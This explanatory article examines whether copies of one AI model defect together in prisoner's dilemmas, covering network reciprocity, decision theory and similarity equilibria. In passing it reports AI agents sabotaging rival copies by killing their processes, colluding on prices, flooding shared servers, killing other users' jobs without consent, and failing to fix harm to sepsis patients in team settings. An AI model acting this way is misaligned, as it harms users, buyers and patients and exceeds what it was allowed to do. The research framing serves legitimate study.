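# Why copies of one AI model may defect together in prisoner's dilemmas, and whether network structure can restore cooperation

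## The prisoner's dilemma, fleets of copies, and two meanings of "homogeneous"

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators would. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it, using a story about two prisoners in separate rooms who must each decide whether to testify against the other. Biologists, economists and physicists have since used it to study how cooperation survives among self-interested individuals.

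The players can now be AI systems, and several of them can be the same AI system. A company that offers a language model runs it in many sessions at once, and some of those sessions interact with each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe that the agents in a strategic interaction already often run on the same model family, if not the same system, partly because users all want one of the few most capable models. There is also room for many more agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026.

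If copies of one model all defect when they meet in prisoner's dilemmas, each does worse than if all had cooperated. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs, and in some of its models the pattern of who meets whom is enough to sustain cooperation. It is hard to say whether this helps a fleet of AI copies, partly because "homogeneous" means one thing in network theory and another in descriptions of AI populations.

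### The game and its payoffs

If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

Much of the work on the evolution of cooperation uses a simpler version with only two numbers. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector loses nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* calls this the donation game and explains it with two blood donors, John and Bill, each of whom produces a blood factor that the other lacks. If both donate, each gets R = b − c. If neither donates, each gets P = 0. If only John donates, he gets S = −c and Bill gets T = b.

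Take b = 2 and c = 1. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | +2 | 0 |

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) simulated a range of games and found that cooperation was hardest in this one, with T = 2 and S = −1.

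Against a cooperator, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases because the player avoids the cost c = 1 and still receives whatever the partner gives. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. If both players defect, each earns 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated. Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

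(The advantage of defecting is not the same in both columns of every prisoner's dilemma. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, a simulation of language-model agents on networks, uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. It dominates all the same.)

Language models mostly act in line with the argument. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the one-shot game without saying whether the other player was similar to them, and eight defected essentially every time. The ninth, the older GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

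The argument assumes, however, that the partner's choice stays fixed while the player considers changing their own. That assumption is hard to dispute between strangers, but it is open to doubt between two copies of one model, since whatever leads one copy to defect may well lead the other to do the same. How a model ought to reason about its own copy is itself controversial.

### What copies share and what they don't

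A language model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, and a fleet is many copies acting at the same time and affecting one another. All the copies have the same weights, and so the same skills and habits of response, but they may have little else in common.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a good example of how much copies of one model can differ. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Claude then wrote a separate system prompt (the standing instructions a model works under) for each person's agent, and the agents traded on the company's Slack without human intervention. In the run that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and they struck 186 deals worth a little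 over $4,000. One employee had asked for an agent with the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Another wanted the agent to start with low offers and negotiate hard, and a third wanted above all to seem nice to colleagues. Both sides of every deal therefore had the same weights but different instructions, conversation histories and people to represent. The trades show copies of one model working for people whose interests conflict, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. They are not prisoner's dilemmas, though, because either side can walk away.

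Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Really Playing?* that a shared model can correlate the behaviour of agents who look independent from the outside, never communicate and want different things. The correlation is imperfect because copies receive different inputs. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count the minds in a language model, simultaneous instances of the same persona can even hold contradictory beliefs.

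Copies can also diverge by chance, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and draws one at random. In practice, answers can vary even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the model take the most probable piece every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation to how servers handle requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Two copies with identical prompts can therefore give different answers depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

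Kundu and colleagues define an exact copy as one with the same base model, quantization (the numerical precision of the weights), surrounding software and prompt. They think an agent will rarely meet an exact copy of itself.

It helps to have a word for what an agent does, as distinct from what it is made of. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each input the agent can receive. Qiu writes a language-model agent in just this way: the agent draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on a personality prompt, on the history of play with the neighbour in question, and on what the neighbours did in the last round. The history and the neighbours' behaviour change as the game goes on. The personality prompt never does, so it makes sense to count it, like any standing instruction, as part of the policy. (One could also count it as one more input, and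 then all copies of a model would have the same policy by definition, which would make the word useless for telling the cowboy from the hard bargainer.)

In a uniform fleet, every member runs the same policy. Copies that share weights can still run different policies, as the traders at Anthropic show. Members of a uniform fleet can also act differently from one another. Suppose every copy cooperates with probability 0.7 in a given situation, independently of the others. Two copies will both cooperate 49% of the time and both defect 9% of the time. In the other 42%, one exploits the other, even though both run the same rule on the same input.

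### Who meets whom

In the simplest model of a population, which theorists call well-mixed, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a defector earns bx per meeting on average and a cooperator earns bx − c. With the payoffs above and half the population cooperating, the defector averages 1 and the cooperator 0. The gap is always c, however many members cooperate. If players imitate those who earn more, cooperation will most likely die out.

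A network replaces this with a fixed pattern of contacts. Each player sits at a node and meets only its neighbours, the players it is linked to. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. Average degree varies a good deal between real networks. Santos and colleagues cite about 4 for mathematicians linked by joint papers, 15 for biologists, and 30 for film actors.

A lattice is a network laid out as a grid. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes the version that started this line of research, in which each player interacts with the four or eight players immediately around it. Lattices are one type of regular network, in which every node has the same degree, or number of links. A regular network can also be made by linking nodes at random, as long as each gets the same number of links, such as four.

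In a heterogeneous network, nodes differ in degree, and a few nodes, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* notes that researchers often measure heterogeneity by the variance of the degrees. Networks with the same average degree can differ in heterogeneity. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) compare a regular network and a hub network, each with 1,000 nodes and an average of four links per node, and the two behave very differently.

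On a network, a player usually makes one choice for all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. A node with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, earns mb − kc by cooperating and mb by defecting. With b = 2 and c = 1, a node with four neighbours, three of them cooperators, earns 2 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. A hub with sixteen cooperating neighbours earns 16 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. So the network does not change the dilemma for anyone who plays the game once. As long as the neighbours' choices stay fixed, defection dominates at every node of every network, and the hubs gain the most from it.

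A network can change which strategies spread. In evolutionary models, players revise their strategies over time, often by copying a neighbour who earns more, and cooperators who sit next to each other may then earn enough to persist. Theorists call this network reciprocity, and *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) ranks it among the most influential and best quantified mechanisms proposed for escaping the prisoner's dilemma.

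### Two meanings of "homogeneous"

Pinheiro and colleagues call a network homogeneous, or regular, when all individuals play the same number of games. The term describes only the links, so individuals can still behave differently, and in their simulations some cooperate and some defect.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, also study a "homogeneous population", meaning that all their agents share one underlying model and receive identical prompts. Here the word describes only the players, whatever the links between them. Qiu uses it in this sense too, writing that "strictly homogeneous populations yield trivial dynamics". To avoid this, Qiu gives the agents different personalities, but still includes a regular network among those they play on.

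Whether a network is regular is independent of whether the fleet on it is uniform, as an example with five copies shows. In a ring, which is a one-dimensional lattice, each copy has two neighbours. In a star, the hub has four neighbours and the other four copies have only the hub. Each network can hold a uniform fleet, in which all five copies always defect, or a mixed one, in which two linked copies always cooperate and the other three always defect. Because the two cooperators are linked, one of them must be the hub in the star. The payoffs are again b = 2 and c = 1.

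| | Ring (regular network) | Star (heterogeneous network) |
|---|---|---|
| **One policy** | All five earn 0 | All five earn 0 |
| **Two policies** | The cooperators earn 0 each, the two defectors next to them +2 each, the last defector 0 | The hub earns −2, the other cooperator +1, the three defectors +2 each |

All four combinations are possible, so whether a network is regular does not determine whether the fleet on it is uniform, or the reverse. Experiments have used larger versions of these combinations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put agents running a single language model on a lattice of 625 nodes, and on a heterogeneous network of 604 nodes with degrees from 2 to 16. If the agents all have the same instructions, these are the two cases in the top row. Qiu's simulations cover the bottom row. They put fifty agents running one small model,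 Llama 3.2, under sixteen different personality prompts, on a regular network of degree four and on a network with hubs.

The distinction matters because the best-known results concern the links and are easily misapplied to the players. Pinheiro and colleagues found that regular networks let cooperators and defectors coexist, while hubs can tip a whole population into cooperation, or into defection if the cooperators start badly. Hubs make the number of neighbours unequal but leave the copies' policies just as alike, so calling a fleet of identical copies "homogeneous" does not imply that it needs hubs.

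Researchers are already applying network results to AI agents. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) describes hubs as amplifying cooperation and takes its network framework from earlier studies of this kind, though it also cites a finding that spatial structure sometimes inhibits cooperation. Qiu, more cautiously, leaves open whether language-model agents follow the same laws of network structure as the simple agents in older models.

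Those simple agents could switch strategies, which a fleet may be unable to do. In the simulations by Pinheiro and colleagues, a randomly chosen individual adopts a randomly chosen neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs. Cooperation spreads because the population contains two strategies and individuals can switch between them. A uniform fleet with a fixed policy has only one rule, which never changes, and this raises the question of how much of what theorists have learned about lattices and hubs still holds for it.

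## When copies of one model face a prisoner's dilemma at all

Whether two copies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on their payoffs, which shared weights do not determine. If all the copies work for one owner and only the owner's total counts, there is no dilemma. There may be one if the copies work for different people or are each scored on their own results.

### One payoff or several

Suppose a company owns two copies that play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and it adds up their payoffs. When a copy cooperates, it loses 1 and the other copy gains 2, so the company gains 1 whatever the other copy does. The total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so a copy that maximises this total has no reason to defect.

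*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a strict social dilemma as one where cooperating always raises the group's total payoff, even though defecting earns the individual more. Copies with a common payoff can't face such a dilemma, because no copy can earn more for itself while the total falls.

Copies of one model can face a prisoner's dilemma when they act for separate users. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds, each managed by AI and with $10,000 left to spend. Both funds value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar, and the other town's streets at nothing. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate,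 that fund gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Whatever the other fund does, giving to the climate lowers a fund's own total by 10,000 units and raises the other's by 20,000, which is the game with b = 2 and c = 1 on a larger scale.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that shared weights do little to align copies with different instructions. Three instances of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage one another, disabling accounts and running scripts that found and killed the others' processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The choice between sabotage and restraint may well have been a prisoner's dilemma, although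 the contest over the language was not, since only one language could win.

### How much weight on the other's payoff is enough

A copy may also fall between these cases, working mainly for its own user but giving some weight to the other side's outcome. This might come from its training or instructions, or from a concern for copies as such. Let w be the weight, so that the copy maximises its own payoff plus w times its partner's. At w = 0 it counts only its own payoff, and at w = 1 it counts both equally, as copies with a common owner would.

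Cooperating lowers the copy's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, whatever the partner does. The quantity the copy maximises therefore changes by wb − c, so the copy should cooperate when w > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the weight w has to be above 1/2.

The threshold is sharp. At w = 0.4, cooperating costs 1 and is worth only 0.8 to the copy, so it always defects, just like a copy with no concern for its partner. At w = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2, so the copy always cooperates. If a whole fleet has the same weight, a small change across 1/2 switches every copy at once. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. A node with k neighbours incurs a cost of kc to give them kb in total, so k cancels out and a hub needs the same weight as a node with one link.

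Users can get the same effect with a contract. If cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, and each hands a third of their earnings to the other, then a player who cooperates loses two thirds of 1 and gets back a third of 2. These amounts are equal, so any larger share makes cooperation the better choice. In the example that Willis and colleagues use, b is 3 and c is 1, and the break-even share is a quarter. If any number of players split all their earnings equally, they again have a common payoff. Contracts can also reflect who interacts with whom. When three players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, a quarter is still enough if each player gives it to the one whose cooperation they depend on. If they divide the money evenly between the other two, they need to hand over two fifths.

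The rule w > c/b holds only for the donation game. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Qiu used, a copy needs w above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. At w = 1/2, it would defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors.

In other games, agents can be close to full agreement and still do badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents who each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, which is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Whenever they tie above 0, either agent gains by dropping one level, and in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2.

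### Failures that look like joint defection

Copies can all make the same choice and do badly without any of them defecting. One test for joint defection is whether a single copy would have done worse by choosing differently, since a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0. Another useful test is whether the copies would still fail if they all shared one payoff.

| | If one copy had switched alone | If all had a common payoff |
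|---|---|---|
| **Joint defection** | It would have earned less | The reason to defect disappears |
| **Coordination failure** | It would usually have earned more | They still don't know who should do what |
| **The same mistake by every copy** | It would have earned more | They still have the facts wrong |
| **Diffusion of responsibility** | The result would have been better for all | Each can still leave the job to the others |

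(The word "usually" allows for games like Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. If both are after hares, one who switches to the stag alone gets nothing. But once the other is hunting the stag, joining in is best, so there is no temptation to defect.)

**Shared computing.** *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment with both a shared mistake and a coordination failure. Sixteen agents running the same model each had to finish one job before a deadline, on either of two servers. Server B could take two jobs per round. Server A had broken down and recovered, and could take six, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

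In one test, twelve agents had yet to finish, and their instructions did not explain that A might recover. Two models made 1,152 such decisions and never chose A. An agent that tried A alone would have been certain to succeed, while its chance at B was 2 in 12. Every copy had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same old report. Given a more detailed report and 69 more words on how A could recover, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time.

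In another test, agents that knew the facts failed in a different way. Nine agents saw a record of a successful job at server A. In all 24 runs with Haiku and the added explanation, all nine chose A, which served six of them while B stood idle. Together the two servers could have handled eight. With the others all at A, an agent had a 6 in 9 chance of being served there but would have been certain of success at B, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, was enough to spread them out and finish more jobs. *DPBench* (2026) shows the same need for differences with philosophers who need two forks to eat. If they all follow one fixed rule and pick up the left fork, none can eat until something makes them act differently. Such differences don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each copy does better by defecting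 whatever the others do.

A shared quota can also produce a real dilemma. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity began sending requests thirty times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. This was joint defection if an agent that held back would only have lost its place to the others, but Anthropic does not report what would have happened to such an agent. Anthropic's clearest case is an explicit prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly and with communication. The agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment.

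Sellers of the same product face a prisoner's dilemma when they set prices. They earn most together if all keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the rest, and if all undercut, all lose profit. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation, and language models are quite good at it when the game repeats. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly out of concern about price wars. Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale cost and a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

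Sellers can collude without all being copies of one model. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the tendency to collude depends on the particular model, and mixing models does not in itself reduce it. Only markets in which every firm ran a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Collusion is cooperative only for the sellers, who are the players in this dilemma, and buyers would rather they defected.

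### A software team with one goal

Diffusion of responsibility is easiest to see in a team that has no conflict of interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either a single agent or a team of nine write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. All nine ran the same model. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, giving each one part, and the coders had no direct contact with each other.

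The task's two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 per treatment, that came to an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents were not in conflict with one another, since the whole team had the same two goals.

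With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for two other models. To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. Coders tended to stay within their assigned part, even when they saw harm that an agent working alone would have tried to fix.

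A statistical adjustment like this can't prove the cause, but the results of the remedies support the same explanation. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap. The most effective remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The explanation is weaker for the team's other programming task, a news recommender. The gaps there ran from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

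Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had already found that AI teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. But no coder in the sepsis team had its own payoff to protect, so the sepsis study does not show a prisoner's dilemma. This also explains why naming a lead could work so well, as no coder stood to lose by it.

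### One agent per user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a budget of computing tokens, programmers waiting to merge code before a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips. In each, they compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, all running the same model. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send messages.

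| Setting | What counts as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| **Code merging** | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| **Clinic** | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| **Group orders** | One user's special request honoured | 88% | 44% |

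The token budget looks most like a prisoner's dilemma. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs needing 288 million tokens and a budget of 100 million. Each could gain at the others' expense by leaving their own jobs running. But Rosa had told her agent that Friday would be fine, and Omar had told his to drop as many of his jobs as necessary, so those two had little to gain from keeping their jobs running. All the jobs started automatically, so an agent that did nothing used up the budget anyway, and many did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

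Agents running GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. So although the behavior resembles defection, it doesn't seem to fit a prisoner's dilemma, where each defection lowers the total.

At the clinic, the agents were, if anything, too considerate. They could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment, which the rules allowed. When Opus 5 received all the facts in one call, 75% of the patients whose deadline it missed got an appointment on a later day instead.

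The group orders failed for yet another reason. In one, a man with coeliac disease had asked for two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues could have proper meals, and overriding his request did not exploit him. Across these scenarios, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while just rerunning them fixed 46%.

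Of the two studies, only *Worse Together* has the separate payoffs that a real dilemma requires, and most of the failures it traces are inaction, excessive caution and late messages. Paliskara and colleagues scored either the group's outcome or whether one user's request succeeded. To establish joint defection, they would have to change one agent's choice, keep the others' choices fixed and measure what that agent's own user gained or lost.

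## How a model reasons when its opponent is a copy

A researcher can hold the other agents' choices fixed, but a copy deciding what to do can only imagine what would happen if it chose differently. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the copy should imagine the other copy's choice staying the same in that case.

Discussions of play against a copy usually use the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two exact copies of one agent play once, at the same time and without communicating. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, credit Steven Brams and David Lewis with pointing out how closely such a game resembles Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or the box plus $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it expected the person to leave the $1,000,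 and nothing otherwise. Taking the $1,000 always adds $1,000 to what the person gets, but the people who leave it are nearly always the ones who get the $1 million. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting corresponds to taking the $1,000, and the copy corresponds to the predictor.

### Why defect against a copy?

With b = 2 and c = 1, the argument for defecting runs as follows.

1. The copies choose separately, so neither choice causes the other.
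2. Whatever the other copy does, it will do regardless of what this copy chooses.
3. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whichever choice the other copy makes.
4. If one option earns more in every situation that the player can't affect, the player should choose it.

A player who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses between acts by what they cause. If q is the probability that the other copy cooperates, cooperating is worth bq − c and defecting is worth bq. Learning that the opponent is an exact copy may change q, but defecting is still worth c more than cooperating.

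A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that the copies will make the same choice, predict that both will defect, and still think that each is right to do so. Two rational players then get 0, while two irrational ones would get 1. The usual defense is that the game rewards irrationality, because each cooperator benefits from facing another cooperator and would have done even better by defecting.

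### Why cooperate with a copy?

The argument for cooperating starts from the likeness between the copies.

1. The copies have the same weights, instructions and input, so they will make the same choice.
2. Either both will cooperate or both will defect.
3. Joint cooperation gives each copy 1, and joint defection gives it 0.
4. A player should choose the act that goes with the better of the outcomes that can really occur.

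Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Players who know that they think alike should expect to reach the same answer, so they should choose the one that is best when everyone chooses it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) leads to the same choice through a more general argument. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an EDT agent as picking the action that would be the best news to learn it had performed. The single probability q is replaced by q(C), the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one does, and q(D), the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating is worth b·q(C) − c and defecting is worth b·q(D). For copies that always match, q(C) is 1 and q(D) is 0, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.

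The standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. EDT appears to advise against smoking, because quitting would be evidence that one lacks the gene. But quitting wouldn't change one's genes, so it looks pointless for anyone who enjoys smoking. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, is meant to preserve cooperation between copies without advising smokers to quit. An agent using FDT asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. Two copies run the same procedure, so if one answered differently, the other would too. The gene does not depend on the procedure, so the smoker can carry on smoking.

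Both sides can accept that exact copies will make the same choice. They disagree about whether this should affect an agent's decision, given that neither copy can influence the other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should, at least for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict. Kundu and colleagues study how language models actually choose and leave the philosophical question open.

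### How similar is similar enough?

Most copies differ at least in their prompts, so they will not always make the same choice. Let their similarity, s, be the probability, from one player's viewpoint, that the other would change its choice in the same way. Suppose both copies are about to defect and one considers cooperating instead. Cooperating lowers its payoff by c for certain. With probability s, the other copy makes the same change and raises the first copy's payoff by b. The expected gain is sb − c, so cooperating is better when s > c/b. In the running example, c/b is 1/2.

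The same threshold applies to switching from cooperation to defection. If both copies are about to cooperate, a copy that switches saves c but loses b with probability s, so it gains only if s is below c/b.

A copy that gives weight w to its partner's payoff cooperates when w > c/b, the same form as Hamilton's rule for cooperation between relatives. But w is a preference and s is a belief, so a copy that cares only about its own payoff can still cooperate if s is high enough, provided it treats its choice as evidence of what its partner will do. Such a copy will defect at any value of s if it follows CDT and the similarity is only a correlation.

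Kundu and colleagues formalized this reasoning as a similarity equilibrium. The definition applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. When everyone follows the same policy, a player considering a different one assumes that each of the others will also switch to it with probability s and otherwise keep the current policy. The shared policy is a similarity equilibrium if no alternative would give the player a higher expected payoff.

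At s = 0, the others never follow, so the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is joint defection. At s = 1, the others always follow, so each player in effect chooses for everyone, and the equilibrium must be the best common policy. Between these limits, the donation game's only equilibrium is for everyone to defect when s is below c/b and for everyone to cooperate when s is above it.

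With other payoffs, the change from defection to cooperation can be gradual. With Qiu's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, copies always defect up to s = 1/4 and always cooperate from s = 2/3. Between those values they cooperate with probability (4s − 1)/(1 + s), which is 2/3 when s is 1/2. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of s. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes customers from the other. This game has no similarity equilibrium when s is between 2/5 and 1/2.

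Similarity guarantees less as the number of players grows. If each other player follows with probability s, all n − 1 of them follow with probability s^(n−1). Kundu and colleagues proved that a player's equilibrium payoff can fall short of the payoff from the best common policy by at most 1 − s^(n−1) times the gap between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. At s = 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5% of the gap for two players, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The guarantee is therefore almost useless for a large fleet unless the copies are almost perfectly alike.

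But this is a worst case. In some dilemmas, extra players make little difference. On a network, the number of neighbours cancels out of the threshold for s just as it does for w, so a hub needs the same similarity as a node with one link. In a public goods game where players contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally, the threshold is 1/2 for three players and 0.63 for ten, and it stays below 2/3 for any number of players.

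### What a copy learns from its own choice

The argument for cooperating relied on exact copies making the same choice, but copies of a language model share only a probability distribution over choices. Suppose again that each copy cooperates with probability 0.7 and knows this. The other copy's chance of cooperating is then 0.7 whatever this one does, so cooperating has an expected value of 0.4 and defecting has an expected value of 1.4. Because a copy's choice gives no evidence about what the other will choose, it should defect even under EDT.

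A copy that doesn't know its own cooperation rate is in a different position. By cooperating, it gets some evidence that the rate is high, and the other copy has the same rate. Under EDT it should cooperate when b·q(C) − c is greater than b·q(D), that is, when

q(C) − q(D) > c/b.

The difference on the left now does the work of s. To calculate it, let A be 1 if this copy cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let B be the same for the other copy. The difference equals the covariance of A and B divided by the variance of A. If both copies draw independently from the same unknown rate p, whose average is m, the covariance is the variance of p, and the variance of A is m(1 − m). The copy should therefore cooperate when

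Var(p) / [m(1 − m)] > c/b.

In the running example, uncertainty about the rate must account for more than half of the uncertainty about the act. The table shows four beliefs a copy might have, each with an average rate of 1/2.

| Belief about the cooperation rate p | q(C) | q(D) | Difference | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either 0 or 1, equally likely** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
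| **Extremes likelier than the middle (the Jeffreys prior)** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Exactly 1/2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A copy should cooperate if it is sure that its policy is either to always cooperate or to always defect, but doesn't know which. If it considers every rate of cooperation equally likely, it should defect, although a larger benefit would change that. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold falls to 1/4, so the copy should cooperate because its opponent's probability of cooperating is 1/3 higher if the copy cooperates than if it defects.

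(For prisoner's dilemmas in general, the ratio of covariance to variance must exceed g(B) / [R − P + g(A)]. Here g(X) is E(X)(T − R) + [1 − E(X)](P − S), where E(X) is the average of X. In the donation game this comes to c/b. With Qiu's payoffs and an average rate of 1/2, it is 3/7, so a copy that considers every rate equally likely should again defect.)

One reply is that a copy sets its cooperation rate by thinking about the game, rather than just discovering it. If every copy ends up with the rate p that this one settles on, each earns p(b − c) on average, which is highest when they always cooperate. But the random draws affect a model's written reasoning too, so two copies with the same prompt can reach opposite conclusions. A copy that knew how often such reasoning ended in cooperation would again learn nothing about the other copy from its own conclusion.

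Defenders of evidential decision theory make a similar point, called the tickle defence, about the smoking lesion problem. Someone who feels the craving already has evidence of the gene, so smoking adds none. Functional decision theory may not support cooperation here either, because the copies run the same procedure with different random draws, and it is debatable whether changing one copy's answer changes the other's.

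A copy could plausibly know how often it cooperates, because anyone can run the model on the same prompt a hundred times, count the results and include the count in the next prompt.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Much of this dispute disappears for someone who chooses a policy in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two principals who each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. If one principal submits a different policy, the other's policy receives a different number and may act differently, so the principal's choice can causally affect what the opponent does.

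In one example, b is 3 and c is 1, and each policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers their threshold to 0.9, which makes the gap 0.1. Their policy now cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time and the principal gains 0.2 on average. The other policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time and the first principal loses 0.3 on average. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces that principal's average payoff, and joint cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even for principals who follow CDT. At b = 2, the gain and the loss are equal, so joint cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

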